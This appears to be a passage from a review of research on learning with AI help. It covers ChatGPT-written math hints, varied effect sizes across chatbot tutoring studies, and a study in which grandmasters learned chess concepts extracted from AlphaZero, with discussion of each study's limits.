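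In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that, among 274 participants, hints written by ChatGPT improved mathematics learning compared with no help. Hints written by human tutors did not produce a significant gain, but the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly.

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with similar experiments. The effects ranged from a loss of 0.19 standard deviations, in the study by Bastani and colleagues, to a gain of 0.42. Much of this variation may depend on what work the tool replaces. In the Turkish school, students could use the chatbot to avoid solving the kind of problem that would be on the exam. The undergraduates mainly asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. They spent less time drafting their essays and more time reading and searching for information, which probably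 helped them on a test of knowledge.

Most of these studies measured how much people could do alone, not whether they had kept a procedure, a set of facts or a model of why a method works. A student who has memorised the steps for one kind of equation and a student who understands them may get the same mark on an exam that closely matches the practice problems. Only the chatbot's errors in the Turkish study and the types of quiz question in the coding study give much evidence about which kind of knowledge people kept. Researchers could test this by changing the problems after the tutor is removed, so that the old procedure fails but the principle behind it still applies.

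### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) came closer to such a test with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas, then selected ideas that seemed new to human chess and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program. For each idea, they chose positions in which it influenced AlphaZero's move.

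Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of chess positions. They then studied the moves AlphaZero chose in those positions, and finally faced new positions based on the same ideas without seeing its moves. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the final test than in the first.

Because the positions were new, the players can't have succeeded just by remembering the moves they had seen. If the examples caused the improvement, the players must have learned something more general from them. But the study had only four players and no control group that practised without AlphaZero's moves. Some of the gain could have come from getting used to unusual positions, or from a final set that happened to suit these players better. The test also came soon after the lesson, so it can't show whether the players remembered the ideas long term or changed how they played in real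 games.
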